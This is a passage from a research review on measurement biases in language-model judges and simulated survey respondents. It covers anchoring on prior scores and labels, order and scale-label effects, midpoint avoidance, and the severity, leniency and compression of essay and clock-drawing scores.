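| Step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

With the warning, GPT-4.1 gave the summary about 4.04 whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9, so the index in the last column is zero. Without any metadata in the prompt, it gave the same summary 4.50, so the warning had left a fixed deduction of almost half a point. An experiment that compared only low and high anchors would have missed this deduction.

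With the standard prompt, the size of the drop depended on the prior score. A straight line fitted to the results gives a score of about 3.4 after a prior score of 1.0 and about 4.2 after a prior score of 3.9. The 4.2 is almost the same as the score without metadata. With the warning, the score dropped by the same amount whatever the prior score was.

Step-by-step reasoning nearly doubled the index. The total drop also grew, but only because reasoning raised the score without metadata, while the score with a prior score did not change. These results come from one model and one text, so they aren't enough to tell whether reasoning helps. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that anchored least on the SynAnchors questions, was no better than average as a judge.

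### Wrong labels in a compliance system

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 cases from a company system that checks messaging campaigns. People had labelled each case as compliant, drifting or prohibited. A small model, Llama-3-8B, had classified 219 of them correctly and 222 incorrectly.

GPT-4.1 re-examined the 222 errors. It found the right label for 48 of them (21.6%) without metadata and 51 (23.0%) with the revision notice, but only 25 (11.3%) when the prompt contained Llama's wrong label.

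For the 219 cases that Llama had classified correctly, the researchers picked one of the two wrong labels and presented it as the earlier judgement. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these cases fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It switched to the wrong label from the prompt in 17 (10.18%) of the 167 cases it had classified correctly without metadata.

The share of GPT-4.1's answers that matched the wrong label in the prompt rose from 11.4% to 18.7%, while the share of all other wrong answers hardly changed, from 12.3% to 12.8%. Answers matching that label therefore accounted for nearly all the lost accuracy. This is better evidence of anchoring than the study's scores are, because a judge that had only become harsher or more careless would not be expected to favor one wrong label over another.

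Giving Llama's label some weight may have been reasonable. Without metadata, GPT-4.1 was right on 215 of the 441 cases and Llama on 219, so Llama's label was as reliable as GPT-4.1's own judgement. However, the experiment showed GPT-4.1 only wrong labels. In real use about half the labels would have been right, and seeing those might have made GPT-4.1 more accurate. The 10.18% therefore measures the harm from wrong labels, not the net effect of showing labels.

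The warning helped more here than it did for scores. With the warning, accuracy on the 219 cases was 74.4% whether or not the prompt contained a wrong label, and 7 of 163 correct answers (4.3%) switched to that label, compared with 20 of 149 (13.4%) with step-by-step reasoning. But among Llama's errors, the wrong label cut corrections from 29.7% to 22.5% even with the warning.

### Is a prior score evidence or noise?

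The scoring experiment shows that judges' scores depend on earlier scores. For three reasons, most of which Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that judges anchor as people do.

All the prior scores were low, so a judge would give lower scores whether it moved towards the number or marked down anything with a history of failure. Only a test with a prior score above the judge's own could distinguish these two explanations.

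The prior-score prompt also differed from the others by including an attempt number and laying out the metadata differently. No prompt with the same layout contained an irrelevant number. The drop could partly be a reaction to a fourth attempt, or to any number at all.

A judge has some reason to mark down a text after a low prior score, because it has no way to tell that the score is random. Suppose it treats the score as a colleague's and assumes that its own scores are typically off by 0.6 points and the colleague's by 1 point. The precision is then 1/0.36, or 2.8, for its own score and 1 for the colleague's, so the best weight for the colleague's score is 1/3.8, or 0.26. GPT-4.1's index on the summary was 0.27. The constant deduction under the warning is harder to defend, since the prompt had told GPT-4.1 to ignore the metadata.

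An experiment could separate these explanations by changing only one line of the prompt and keeping the layout the same. The texts would be ones that normally score near the middle of the scale, so that scores can rise or fall. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of scores.

| Line in the prompt | Anchoring | Sensible use of evidence | Harshness after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high or low score from an earlier judge | Towards the score | Towards the score | Down after a low score only |
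| The same number, described as a random draw | Towards the number, perhaps less | No change | No change |
| "An earlier version failed", without a score | No change | Down | Down |

The second row matters most because a random number should not affect the grade. Putting the same number in the prompt as a record number would test for numeric priming.

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* uses a similar design, but with opinions instead of scores. Six judges rated the same answers with and without the views of six named people, who were all right, all wrong or evenly split. The judges reacted in opposite directions, so there was no common pull towards the views they had read. The study also suggests that judges could benefit from help, since without the answer key they gave a 4 or 5 to only 73.3% of answers known to be correct, compared with 97.5% with it.

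### Human markers who see earlier marks

Examiners face the same problem when they re-mark scripts that someone else has already marked. In *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, Vidal Rodeiro (2007) used 200 English and 200 Classical Greek scripts from an examination for 16-year-olds in England. Two senior examiners in each subject each re-marked 100 scripts with the original marks and comments visible and the other 100 without them, so every script got one informed and one blind mark from a senior examiner. Two assistant examiners also marked all the scripts blind.

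In Greek, 17% of the seniors' blind marks matched the original marks exactly, compared with 50% of their informed marks. In English, where examiners had to judge the quality of the writing, the figures were 3% and 36%. The seniors were also more generous than the original English markers when they marked blind, averaging 25.3 out of 40 against 22.1. When they could see the original marks, their average was 22.7, so the difference shrank by about four fifths. Seeing the marks didn't make them work faster.

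Vidal Rodeiro suggests that examiners may be unable to ignore an earlier mark, or that they may see from the comments why the first marker gave it and agree. The assistants' blind marks help to decide between these explanations. In English, the seniors' informed marks correlated at .74 with the assistants' marks, compared with .68 for the seniors' blind marks. The original marks therefore contained useful information, and the seniors were partly justified in moving towards them.

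However, averaging the original mark with the blind senior mark would have used that information without showing it to the seniors. The study's correlations and standard deviations imply that this average would have correlated .75 with the assistants' marks. The difference between .74 and .75 is negligible, so showing examiners the earlier mark had no advantage over averaging two independent marks.

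Two studies of exam marking found that earlier marks affect later ones. Murphy (1979), in *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them*, found that removing the marks considerably changed how closely examiners agreed. Garry, McCool and O'Neill (2005), in *Are Moderators Moderate?*, found that moderators of politics exams differed less from the first marker's grade than two independent markers differed from each other. Garry and colleagues attribute this to anchoring and adjustment, and consider independent marking more objective but more expensive.

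None of these studies used random marks, so they don't show how much of the movement was unjustified. The experiment with language models is stronger in that respect because its prior scores were random. But the examiners also had comments to read, which may explain why their marks moved much further than GPT-4.1's scores did.

### Scores given earlier in the same reply

A judge that scores several criteria in one reply creates its own anchors, because it predicts each score from text that includes the earlier ones. Deleting earlier scores from the prompt doesn't remove these anchors.

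*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) describes anchoring in GPT-4, which scored news summaries from 1 to 10 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order. Its scores for coherence and consistency had a correlation of .979, compared with .315 for experts' scores for the same two qualities.

The gap is large, but it doesn't prove that the first score caused the second. A halo effect could produce the same correlation even if GPT-4 scored each criterion in a separate reply. The experts also gave nearly every summary a high score for consistency, and this lack of variation limits how strongly those scores can correlate with others. Sunkavalli notes that such correlations in essay scores mostly reflect real ability.

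A second experiment by Stureborg and colleagues tests carry-over more directly. They varied where coherence came in the order and compared the scores from GPT-3.5, a 2023 model, with the experts' scores. The correlation was slightly lower when coherence came later. It was .400 when coherence came first, .391 when it was second, .359 when it was third and .368 when it was last.

Newer models are still sensitive to the order of the criteria. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six open-weight models score stories on six criteria and news summaries on four, and rotated the criteria. The order had a significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The average gap between a criterion's best and worst position was between 0.21 and 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and the texts. The largest gap was 0.80, for Qwen3.5-9B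 on the summaries.

Changing the order of the criteria changes both a criterion's place in the instructions and the scores written before it, so either could be responsible. To isolate carry-over from earlier scores, a researcher could keep the order fixed and insert a made-up first score into the judge's reply, low in some runs and high in others. If the next score rose and fell with it, the earlier number would have to be the cause.

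The usual precaution is to ask about one criterion at a time, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* does in its main runs. This removes carry-over from earlier scores, but it doesn't remove the halo effect, because the judge may still form the same general impression each time.

When people grade several pieces of work in a row, each score is also influenced by the piece before it. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* distinguishes assimilation, in which a good essay raises the score of the next one, from contrast, in which it makes the next one look worse. A language-model judge avoids both effects if it sees each text in a fresh prompt. If it grades a batch in a single prompt, both could occur and partly cancel out, so an average effect near zero wouldn't show that the scores are independent.

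### Reference answers and expected scores

Some prompts include a sample answer with its score. While evaluating a financial assistant, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that adding one example with a score of 4 changed the scores of unrelated answers. This led them to test five judges with reference answers at every level from 1 to 5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote the references for levels 1 to 4, and one model checked that the other's answer fitted the description of its level.

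When the reference had a score from 1 to 4, the judges tended to give the answers they were grading similar scores. The effect was clearest in DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models. A reference with a score of 5 didn't draw a disproportionate number of scores to 5. It changed 35% to 46% of the scores on one benchmark, compared with a prompt without a reference, but gave the best agreement with human scores.

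The number and the text changed together in this experiment, so either could have caused the shift. Keeping the text and changing only its score would isolate the effect of the score, but wouldn't show whether the judge was anchored or had reasonably adjusted to the scale. A shift alone isn't a fault, since examiners give raters benchmark examples precisely so that they will adjust to them. If a mediocre answer has a 2 beside it, a judge that adjusts to the strict scale this implies will lower all its scores. An anchored judge will move its scores towards 2, lowering those of good answers but raising those of very bad ones. Including some very bad answers in the test would therefore distinguish anchoring from reasonable adjustment.

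An expected score can also get into a prompt by accident. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) used a panel of three models to rate how well other models described short clips. For some clips, the judges' prompt contained a line such as "Expected Intent: 4-5", taken from the average human score. The researchers concluded from an audit that this line raised the ratings. It also made the main comparison partly circular, because they compared the ratings with the same human averages. They then had the panel rescore the same descriptions without the line. This is a rare example of a high anchor in grading, although a judge could reasonably have read the line as an instruction.

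### The order and names of the levels

A rubric usually lists its levels from 1 to 5, and a judge may favour a level because of its place in the list. Xu and colleagues listed the levels in ten orders, with each score appearing equally often in each place. A judge with no preference for position would choose each place 20% of the time. On the news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the level listed last 31% of the time and the one listed first 12%, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 28% of the time and the last 17%. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference for position.

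A judge that favours the last score listed can look lenient when the list runs from 1 to 5, because the last score is the highest, but the same judge would look severe if the list ran from 5 to 1. Telling judges to ignore the order left the preference at 99% of its original strength, and step-by-step reasoning left it at 92%.

Averaging scores over the ten orders, rather than over ten readings in the usual order, changed which of four answers ranked first for 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may only be broken ties. Ten readings in the same order give nearly the same whole number each time, so answers often tie, while averaging over different orders gives decimals that can separate them.

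In the experiments by Li and colleagues, listing the levels from 5 down to 1 changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores on the same benchmark and 46% of Qwen3-8B's. Correlation with human scores rose slightly, from .57 to .58 for GPT-4o and from .51 to .52 for Qwen3-8B, so the usual order is no more correct than its reverse. Renaming the levels changed fewer of GPT-4o's scores, 18% with letter grades and 17% with Roman numerals.

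The numbers at the ends of the scale matter too. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5-mini to grade the same answers on 13 scales and converted the scores to a range from 0 to 100. A further test used an unusual scale, from 6.2 to 7.2. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5-mini gave the maximum in 78.9% of cases, but on the unusual scale it gave a 7.0, which converts to 80, in 58.5% of cases. It seems to have settled on a familiar round number near the top instead of the maximum.

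On that scale, 81.5% of the converted scores differed by more than 10 points from those given on a scale from 0 to 100. On a scale from 1.3 to 2.04, only 12.1% did, because the nearest round number, 2.0, is almost at the maximum. This differs from anchoring on the limits of the scale, which would have produced more scores of 7.2.

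## Midpoint and extreme answers when language models fill in questionnaires

Researchers first defined response styles by studying how people fill in questionnaires. Language models can fill in the same questionnaires, so researchers can compare the models' answers with people's using the same response-style indices. Market researchers and social scientists already use language models as cheap stand-ins for human respondents.

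### An audit of 37 models

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested 37 models on a survey that 263 Lithuanian employees had completed in 2020. The survey has 68 statements about work performance, engagement and attitudes to change, 17 rated on a seven-point scale and the rest on a five-point scale. The models received profiles of 100 of these employees, with details such as age, education and job role, and answered all 68 statements as each person would, in one reply per person.

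All 37 models chose the end points less often than the employees did, by an average of 22 percentage points, and chose the midpoint more often, by an average of 17 percentage points.

| Respondent | End points | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 27% | 21% |
| Average of the 37 models | 5% | 38% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (most end points) | 15% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (fewest end points) | about 0% | 48% |
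| Someone answering at random | 37% | 19% |

The models' answers also varied less from one statement to the next. The standard deviation of a respondent's answers averaged 0.79 scale points for the models and 1.19 for the employees. The shift towards agreement was small, at 0.24 of the standard deviation among people, and all six Claude models shifted towards disagreement.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had already told the models to use the full scale, because several had defaulted to the middle in pilot runs. They then gave six models a stronger instruction to use the extremes and vary their answers as a real person would. The share of answers at the end points rose from 4% to 10%, still far below the employees' 27%. Showing the models three real people's answers made almost no difference.

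### Separating style from content

All 68 statements are about work rather than unrelated subjects, so the shares of end-point and midpoint answers can't be used to separate response style from opinion. A model that imagined lukewarm employees would produce the same shares as one that imagined enthusiastic employees but avoided the end points.

Agreement is easier to separate from content because thirteen of the statements are reverse-keyed, such as "I usually resist new ideas", where agreeing expresses a negative attitude to change. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1, then averaged each respondent's mean for the ordinary statements with their mean for the reverse-keyed ones. Someone who likes change might answer 4 to the ordinary statements and 2 to the reverse-keyed ones. These become 0.75 and 0.25, which average 0.5, meaning no net agreement. Someone who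 answers 4 to both kinds gets 0.75.

The first version of the audit instead used the difference between the two means. That difference is zero for a person who agrees with everything, so it measures how consistently people follow the content. It also compared reversed human answers with unreversed model answers. *Probable but Not Valid*, a follow-up study by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), corrected both mistakes, and the apparent shift of gpt-5.4-mini towards agreement fell from 1.29 standard deviations to 0.21.

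The employees' average answers to the ordinary and reverse-keyed statements were 2.00 points apart on the five-point scale, but the median model's were only 1.20 apart. The models agreed less than the employees with the ordinary statements and more with the reverse-keyed ones, as one would expect if something pulled both averages towards the midpoint. The two shifts nearly cancel in the agreement index, so a model can have a normal agreement score even when its two averages are much closer together than the employees'.

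### Models that return probabilities

The follow-up covered 47 ordinary language models and 14 decision models, which return a probability for each point on the scale instead of writing text. The employees chose an end point in 27.0% of their answers, compared with 2.4% for gpt-5.4-mini. No decision model exceeded 19.6%.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė got a single answer from each decision model by averaging the scale points, weighted by the model's probabilities, and rounding the result. For one employee and the statement "I can plan my work so that I finish it on time", the decision model Jev 1.13 gave the five points probabilities of 0.01, 0.15, 0.53, 0.30 and 0.01. The mean is 3.15, so the recorded answer was 3, although the model gave 4 almost a third of the probability. Averaged over all the profiles, the probabilities were much closer to the distribution of human answers than the rounded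 answers were. Some of the compression in decision models' answers therefore comes from reducing the probabilities to a single rounded answer.

Drawing each answer separately at random from the model's probabilities restores much of the spread, but it loses much of the correlation between answers. Real people who are enthusiastic about one part of their job, for example, tend to be enthusiastic about others.

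Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could appear to favor the midpoint. The researchers fitted a regression to the answers of the 163 other employees and used it to predict answers from the profiles. A regression has no built-in tendency to avoid end points. When they drew answers at random from its predictions, the match with the human distributions was 0.99, where 1 is perfect. When they rounded each prediction to a single answer, the match fell to 0.64, below the median ordinary model's 0.75. The profiles contain so little information about a person's answers that the best guess is nearly the same for everybody.

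Some models seem to give everyone the typical answer. In the original audit, gpt-5.4-mini responded to "I don't like changes" as 30 different employees, about 20 times each, and answered 2 in 552 of 560 cases. The employees' own answers ranged from 1 to 4 with a mean of 2.07, so the model matched the average almost exactly but removed nearly all the differences between people.

But best guesses should leave the averages roughly unchanged, whereas the median model's averages moved towards the middle for both kinds of statement. Best guessing can therefore explain the lack of variation between respondents better than it explains this shift, unless the models also underestimated how positive these employees were.

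Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest another possible cause: a model that picks a 4 early in its reply keeps reusing it. Earlier answers would then act as anchors. This can't be the whole explanation, because decision models also compress the scale, and at least one of them, Tev1 4B, answers each statement almost independently. When the researchers split the survey into three requests, it gave the same rounded answer 98% of the time. It chose end points in only 5% of its answers.

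A wider spread of answers isn't necessarily more accurate. Gemini 3 Flash used all five points of the scale for the item "I don't like changes", but its answers mostly followed one detail in the profile, how relevant the employee had found recent changes at work. Its answers had a correlation of −0.94 with that detail and −0.10 with the employees' actual answers.

Most decision models also had higher agreement scores than people, but for different reasons. Solar Decide Flash agreed more with both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed statements. Microsoft-Decision-1 agreed more only with the reverse-keyed ones. Its average answer to "I usually resist new ideas" was 3.86, compared with 1.86 for the employees. It seems to have read many negative statements as positive. The balanced index counts this as agreement, so it helps to check the index's two halves separately.

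The spread of newer models' answers doesn't appear to be getting closer to the human spread. For the 11 models released after the audit, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the typical spread of answers to a statement was 46% of the human spread, compared with 56% for the older models. The difference isn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so it is weak evidence that the spread is shrinking. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suspect that post-training favours moderate answers, but they didn't test this.

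### The respondent who always picks the midpoint

A model that chooses answers near the middle of the scale can look as though it shares people's opinions. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked ten models 47 questions from the European Social Survey, without assigning them a persona, and compared their answers with those of 50,116 people. To score alignment on each question, they divided the distance between the two answers by the number of points on the scale and subtracted the result from 1.

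On a five-point scale, a respondent who always answers 3 is never more than two points from anyone else's answer, so they can't score below 0.6, while one who always answers 5 can score as low as 0.2. If people's answers were spread evenly over the scale, the first respondent would average 0.76 and the second 0.60. On the questions that all ten models answered, the highest average was 0.745. Real answers aren't spread evenly, so these figures can't be compared directly, but they show that a respondent can get a respectable score by answering 3 to every question, regardless of its content.

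A model's tendency to answer at the midpoint also affects comparisons between groups of people. If one country's citizens give more moderate answers than another's, a model that keeps to the middle will seem to share the more moderate country's values. Wightman and colleagues therefore calculated the alignment scores of an imaginary model that always picks the midpoint, and examined how alignment varied with the extremeness of people's answers. They concluded that extremeness doesn't explain their main findings, such as the closer match with richer and better educated people. It could explain part of the pattern, especially for Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which tend to answer at the midpoint. These two also had the highest average alignment scores on the questions that all ten models answered.

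The audit of 37 models included the same imaginary respondent, but the audit's similarity score also includes correlations between answers and differences between groups. The imaginary respondent's answers never vary, so they show neither, and it scored only 0.099 out of 1. The worst model scored 0.586, so the models clearly do more than pick the midpoint. Even so, a classifier trained to distinguish real respondents from artificial ones recognised the typical model as easily as it did the imaginary respondent.

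### Earlier findings on option order and wording

Earlier research suggested that models had no stable way of using a scale. In 2023, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 43 models and found that their survey answers depended strongly on the order and labels of the options. Adjusting for these effects moved the answers towards an even spread over the options, as if the models were choosing at random. Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues found that models did not reliably show the response biases that wording produces in people, including acquiescence, and that they reacted to some wording changes that make no difference to people.

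The newer models are not answering at random, because random answers would include more end points than people choose, and the models in the audit chose far fewer. Their answers also depend on what the statements say. In all 31 models that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested repeatedly, answers to ordinary and reverse-keyed statements were negatively correlated, as expected when answers reflect content. The median reliability over repeated runs was 0.87, compared with a published figure of 0.78 for people who take such surveys twice.

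However, the audit didn't vary the order of the options, so it doesn't show that order effects have disappeared. Xu and colleagues still found them in judges. Switching the survey from Lithuanian to English also changed the average answer to a statement by 0.26 points, about five times the difference between two identical runs.

The audit doesn't overturn the finding on wording effects either. Tjuatja and colleagues tested whether changing a question shifts models' answers the way it shifts people's, while the audit compared how models and people use the scale when the question stays the same. A model could overuse the midpoint and still react to rewording quite differently from a person.

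### From questionnaires to judging

A model that avoids the end points of a questionnaire may not avoid them as a judge. Describing itself, playing a respondent and scoring an essay are different tasks, and a model may give middling answers for different reasons in each.

When a model gives its own opinion on a political question, the midpoint may be a way of staying neutral. In the study by Wightman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tended towards the midpoint and had the highest rate of refusals and invalid answers, at 20.8%. Mistral Large also tended towards the midpoint, but its rate was only 0.8%, so caution about sensitive questions may not explain the tendency in every model. A model playing an employee has to infer a stranger's opinions from a few facts, whereas a model acting as a judge has the whole essay and a rubric, and some scores are easier to defend than others.

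Models don't always move towards the middle, even in questionnaires. The follow-up by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė cites work by Aadesh Salecha and colleagues in which models shifted their personality test answers towards the socially desirable end when they could infer that someone was assessing them.

Models can also show the opposite pattern when they judge. GPT-5-mini usually gave the maximum score when it graded answers from 0 to 5 in the study by Kim and colleagues, whereas the related gpt-5.4-mini chose an end point in only 2.4% of its questionnaire answers. These are different models, and the graded answers may have been good, but the contrast is large enough that we should not assume that avoiding end points in questionnaires carries over to grading.

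The questionnaire results are better treated as a hypothesis about judges. To test it, a researcher could measure how often many models choose the midpoint on a questionnaire, then have the same models score benchmark examples that range from very bad to excellent. If midpoint answers come from how a model turns impressions into numbers, the models that choose the midpoint most often should also be the judges whose scores rise least as quality improves. If models choose the midpoint because they have little information, judges should compress their scores mainly when quality is hard to determine. If models choose it to stay neutral on sensitive subjects, the middling scores should largely disappear when they judge something uncontroversial, such as the grammar of an essay.

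## Severity, leniency and clustered scores in language-model judges

The language models that filled in questionnaires kept to the middle of the scale. Models used as judges vary more. Some also keep to the middle, but others cluster their scores around one high number, and many score more harshly than people do.

### Rating chief executives from memory

Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, compare published ratings from companies with five-point scales. Managers at these companies hardly ever give the two lowest ratings, and most employees get the middle rating or the one above it.

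Rilke and Sliwka tested whether a language model would do the same by asking GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate the 2024 performance of every chief executive in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Each prompt named one executive and one company and listed five levels, from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding". It contained no profits or share prices, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training.

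GPT-5-mini gave about 60% of the executives a 3, "meets expectations", and almost none a 1, for an average of 3.41. These scores could be accurate, because most people who run very large companies may well meet expectations. A second prompt ruled out that explanation by defining the levels as fifths of the group, from 5 for the best 20% to 1 for the worst 20%, so the average should be 3. GPT-5-mini put 0.2% of the executives in the lowest fifth and 3.4% in the next, and its average rose to 3.57.

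Ignorance can explain part of this, because the middle fifth is the safest guess for an executive the model knows nothing about. But safe guesses would leave the average at 3, so the extra half point is leniency.

In a second study, GPT-5-mini wrote 540 job applications at five levels of quality, and a separate copy of the model rated them without knowing the intended level. With the ordinary labels, applications from the lowest level mostly got a 2 or a 3, and those from the level above clustered around 3 and 4. Ratings of the best applications were closer to the intended levels. However, the intended level may not match the actual quality of an application. The paper's example of a very bad application is a coherent paragraph from an inexperienced graduate who is punctual and willing to learn. A rater could reasonably think that it needs improvement but isn't unsatisfactory, so some of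 the apparent leniency may come from the weakest applications being better than intended.

### Ratings based on an objective signal

The third study used data from an earlier experiment by David Kusterer and Dirk Sliwka, in which online workers typed out text from hard-to-read images. Each worker completed ten pages of ten images. A supervisor saw the result for one randomly chosen page and then rated the worker's performance on all ten pages. Supervisors also knew that the average worker got 42.5% of the images right, with a standard deviation of 15.5 points. GPT-5-mini received the same information.

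A worker who got three of the ten images on the page right probably did better than 30% overall, because one page is a small sample and most workers score higher. The best estimate lies between 30% and the average of 42.5%. Rilke and Sliwka call this kind of estimate the Bayesian benchmark, since it combines the new evidence with what the rater already knew about workers.

On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5-mini's ratings followed the benchmark almost exactly. Each rating was about 20.2 plus 0.525 times the percentage on the page, or 36 for the worker with three correct images. The human supervisors' ratings had a similar slope on average (0.573), but supervisors who saw the same result gave very different ratings. They also added almost 10 points when they knew the rating would set the worker's bonus, whereas GPT-5-mini's ratings didn't change. The model's average error was about 9 points smaller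 than the supervisors' without the bonus and 13 points smaller with it.

These ratings vary only about half as much as the results on the page, but a rater who followed the page more closely would make larger errors.

Rilke and Sliwka also repeated the study with the two five-point scales. When the levels were fifths of the group, GPT-5-mini's ratings showed neither leniency nor an excess of 3s. With the ordinary labels, leniency was much weaker than before, but 56.5% of the workers still got a 3. The model had the same evidence about each worker in both cases, so the labels must have caused the difference. The prompt didn't specify how far above average a worker had to be to "exceed expectations".

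The reason the leniency faded is less clear. Unlike the first study, the typing task involves anonymous workers and supplies both a result and the group average. Any of these differences could have reduced the leniency. All three studies also used only one small model.

### Twelve judges and the same essays

Sunkavalli's audit of essay scoring covers more judges and has a human score for every essay. Sunkavalli preregistered the hypotheses and the rules for deciding them before collecting the data. The audit used 977 Brazilian practice essays for ENEM, the national school-leaving exam, which awards 0 to 200 points, in steps of 40, for each of five skills. It also used 1,400 essays from four sets in ASAP, a public collection of essays by American students. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored every Brazilian essay three times. Only eleven scored the English essays, because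 the provider withdrew one model midway through the study.

Because every judge scored the same essays, simple averages are enough to compare their severity, unlike in the German test that Eckes analysed.

| Judge | Average difference from the human score (out of 1,000) | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | .50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | .50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | .51 |
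| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | .56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | .47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | .53 |

Only Llama 3.3 70B gave higher scores than people did. The table includes the most lenient and the most severe of the 12 judges, which were 219 points apart, or 44 points per skill, more than one step on the ENEM scale. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation with the human scores but was among the harshest judges. Two successive versions of Claude Sonnet were 133 points apart.

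The Brazilian human scores come from websites that correct practice essays, and nothing is known about who gave them. If those correctors were generous, the models would look more severe than they are. This wouldn't affect the 219-point spread, which involves only the models.

The English essays have a better reference, because two trained raters scored each one. All 11 judges gave lower scores on average than these raters on all four sets. Averaged over the sets, the most lenient judge scored 12% of the score range below the raters, and the most severe scored 31% below. The two raters differed by at most 1% of the range. The gap between the most lenient and most severe judge was 15% to 33%, depending on the set. The extremes of 11 judges will usually be further apart than two people are, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The standard deviation of severity was 8 to 15 times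 as large for the judges as for the two raters.

That pair of raters was closely matched, however. In the German test, the fair averages of the 18 trained raters spanned 41% of the score range. The judges therefore differ far more than that pair did, but no more than trained raters sometimes do.

Severity also depends on the prompt, so a severity figure describes a judge with a particular prompt. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubric, the judges kept nearly the same order from lenient to severe in Portuguese (a rank correlation of .89), but the order changed much more in English (.56).

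Differences in severity accounted for 16.7% of the variance in the Brazilian scores. Another 14.3% came from disagreements about particular essays that the judges' general severity did not explain. Hoyt and Kerns found similar disagreements among human raters.

### How general is the harshness?

Other studies also found that language models usually score essays more harshly than human raters do. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, found that post-trained models tended to score below human raters, mainly by a constant amount. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, had 18 open-weight models score 1,000 essays by American students on a scale from 1 to 6. Twelve averaged below the human raters. The models' averages ranged from 0.49 points below the human average for gpt-oss-20b to 0.28 above it for DeepSeek-V4-Pro,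 while the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash almost matched it.

Yang, Wang and Zhai (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge*, used GPT-4 to decide whether science teachers' comments on classroom videos showed a particular skill. GPT-4 was more lenient than all three human raters and a conventional scoring model trained on human scores. The raters differed much more on comments about how the teacher in the video responded to pupils than on comments about the pupils' ideas. Yang and colleagues think comments about the teacher's responses leave more room for interpretation.

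### Compression and regression to the mean

On the Brazilian essays, Sunkavalli's judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human scores on average and the strongest fifth 216 points below. This looks like scale compression, but errors in the human scores could produce the same pattern.

Suppose every essay deserves a 600 and the human scores are scattered around 600 by chance. The top-scoring fifth of the essays might average 700 and the bottom fifth 500. A perfect judge would give every essay a 600, so it would seem to overrate the bottom fifth by 100 points and underrate the top fifth by 100. Because of regression to the mean, essays picked for their extreme scores tend to get less extreme scores from any other judge.

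The English essays had two raters, which makes it possible to check for regression to the mean. Sunkavalli sorted the essays by the first rater's scores, then compared the judges with the second rater. An essay may reach the top group because the first rater was too generous, but the second rater had no part in the sorting and is no more likely to be generous with that essay than with any other. If the judges still score lower relative to the second rater in the top group than in the bottom group, regression to the mean isn't the reason.

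All 11 judges compressed the scale on two of the four sets, 1 and 7. Their gap from the second rater became more negative as essays improved, with a median slope of 14% of the score range on set 1 and 27% on set 7. Set 2 showed no compression. The slope reversed on set 8, a set of long narratives, where the judges separated strong and weak essays more than the raters did. Compression is therefore real on some tasks, but the Brazilian figures probably exaggerate it.

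Rangel and Davalos found that all 18 models they tested compressed the scale. The models gave a 2, 3 or 4 in 97% of cases, compared with 85% for the human raters. Kimi-K2.6 compressed the scale too, even though its average score was within 0.01 points of the human average. A judge can therefore be neither severe nor lenient overall and still score inaccurately at both ends of the scale.

These essays had only one human score each in the comparison, so regression to the mean could again explain part of the effect, but it can't explain all of it. The median model's scores had 0.62 times the spread of the human scores. Human error widens the human spread, but human raters agree fairly well on this collection (.745, where 1 is perfect). If that figure is treated as a correlation, error-free scores would still have about 0.86 times the spread of the actual human scores.

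Some of the compression comes from the criteria the judges apply rather than how they use the scale. The human scores correlated at .73 with essay length, compared with a median of .42 for the models. A judge that gives less credit for length will give lower scores to many of the essays that people rate highest. The median model scored the longest fifth of the essays 0.78 points below the human raters and the shortest fifth 0.52 points above. Rangel and Davalos accept that the models may be closer to the rubric, in which case part of the error is in the human scores.

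### Avoiding a score or failing to see the difference

Clock drawings provide a cleaner test of whether judges avoid the lowest and highest scores. Doctors ask patients to draw a clock face as a quick check for cognitive decline, and score the drawing from 0 to 5. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* used about 100 drawings from each score level, so a judge couldn't do well by always giving the most common score.

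Of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, GPT-5 scored 57 as a 1. Of the 100 that deserved a 5, it scored 60 as a 4 and only 22 as a 5. The study interprets both results as a reluctance to use the end points of the scale.

This interpretation fits the bottom of the scale. GPT-5 gave a 0 to about a third of the worst drawings but to only two of those that deserved a 1. It could evidently tell many of the worst drawings from those that deserved a 1, and a drawing had to be very bad to get a 0.

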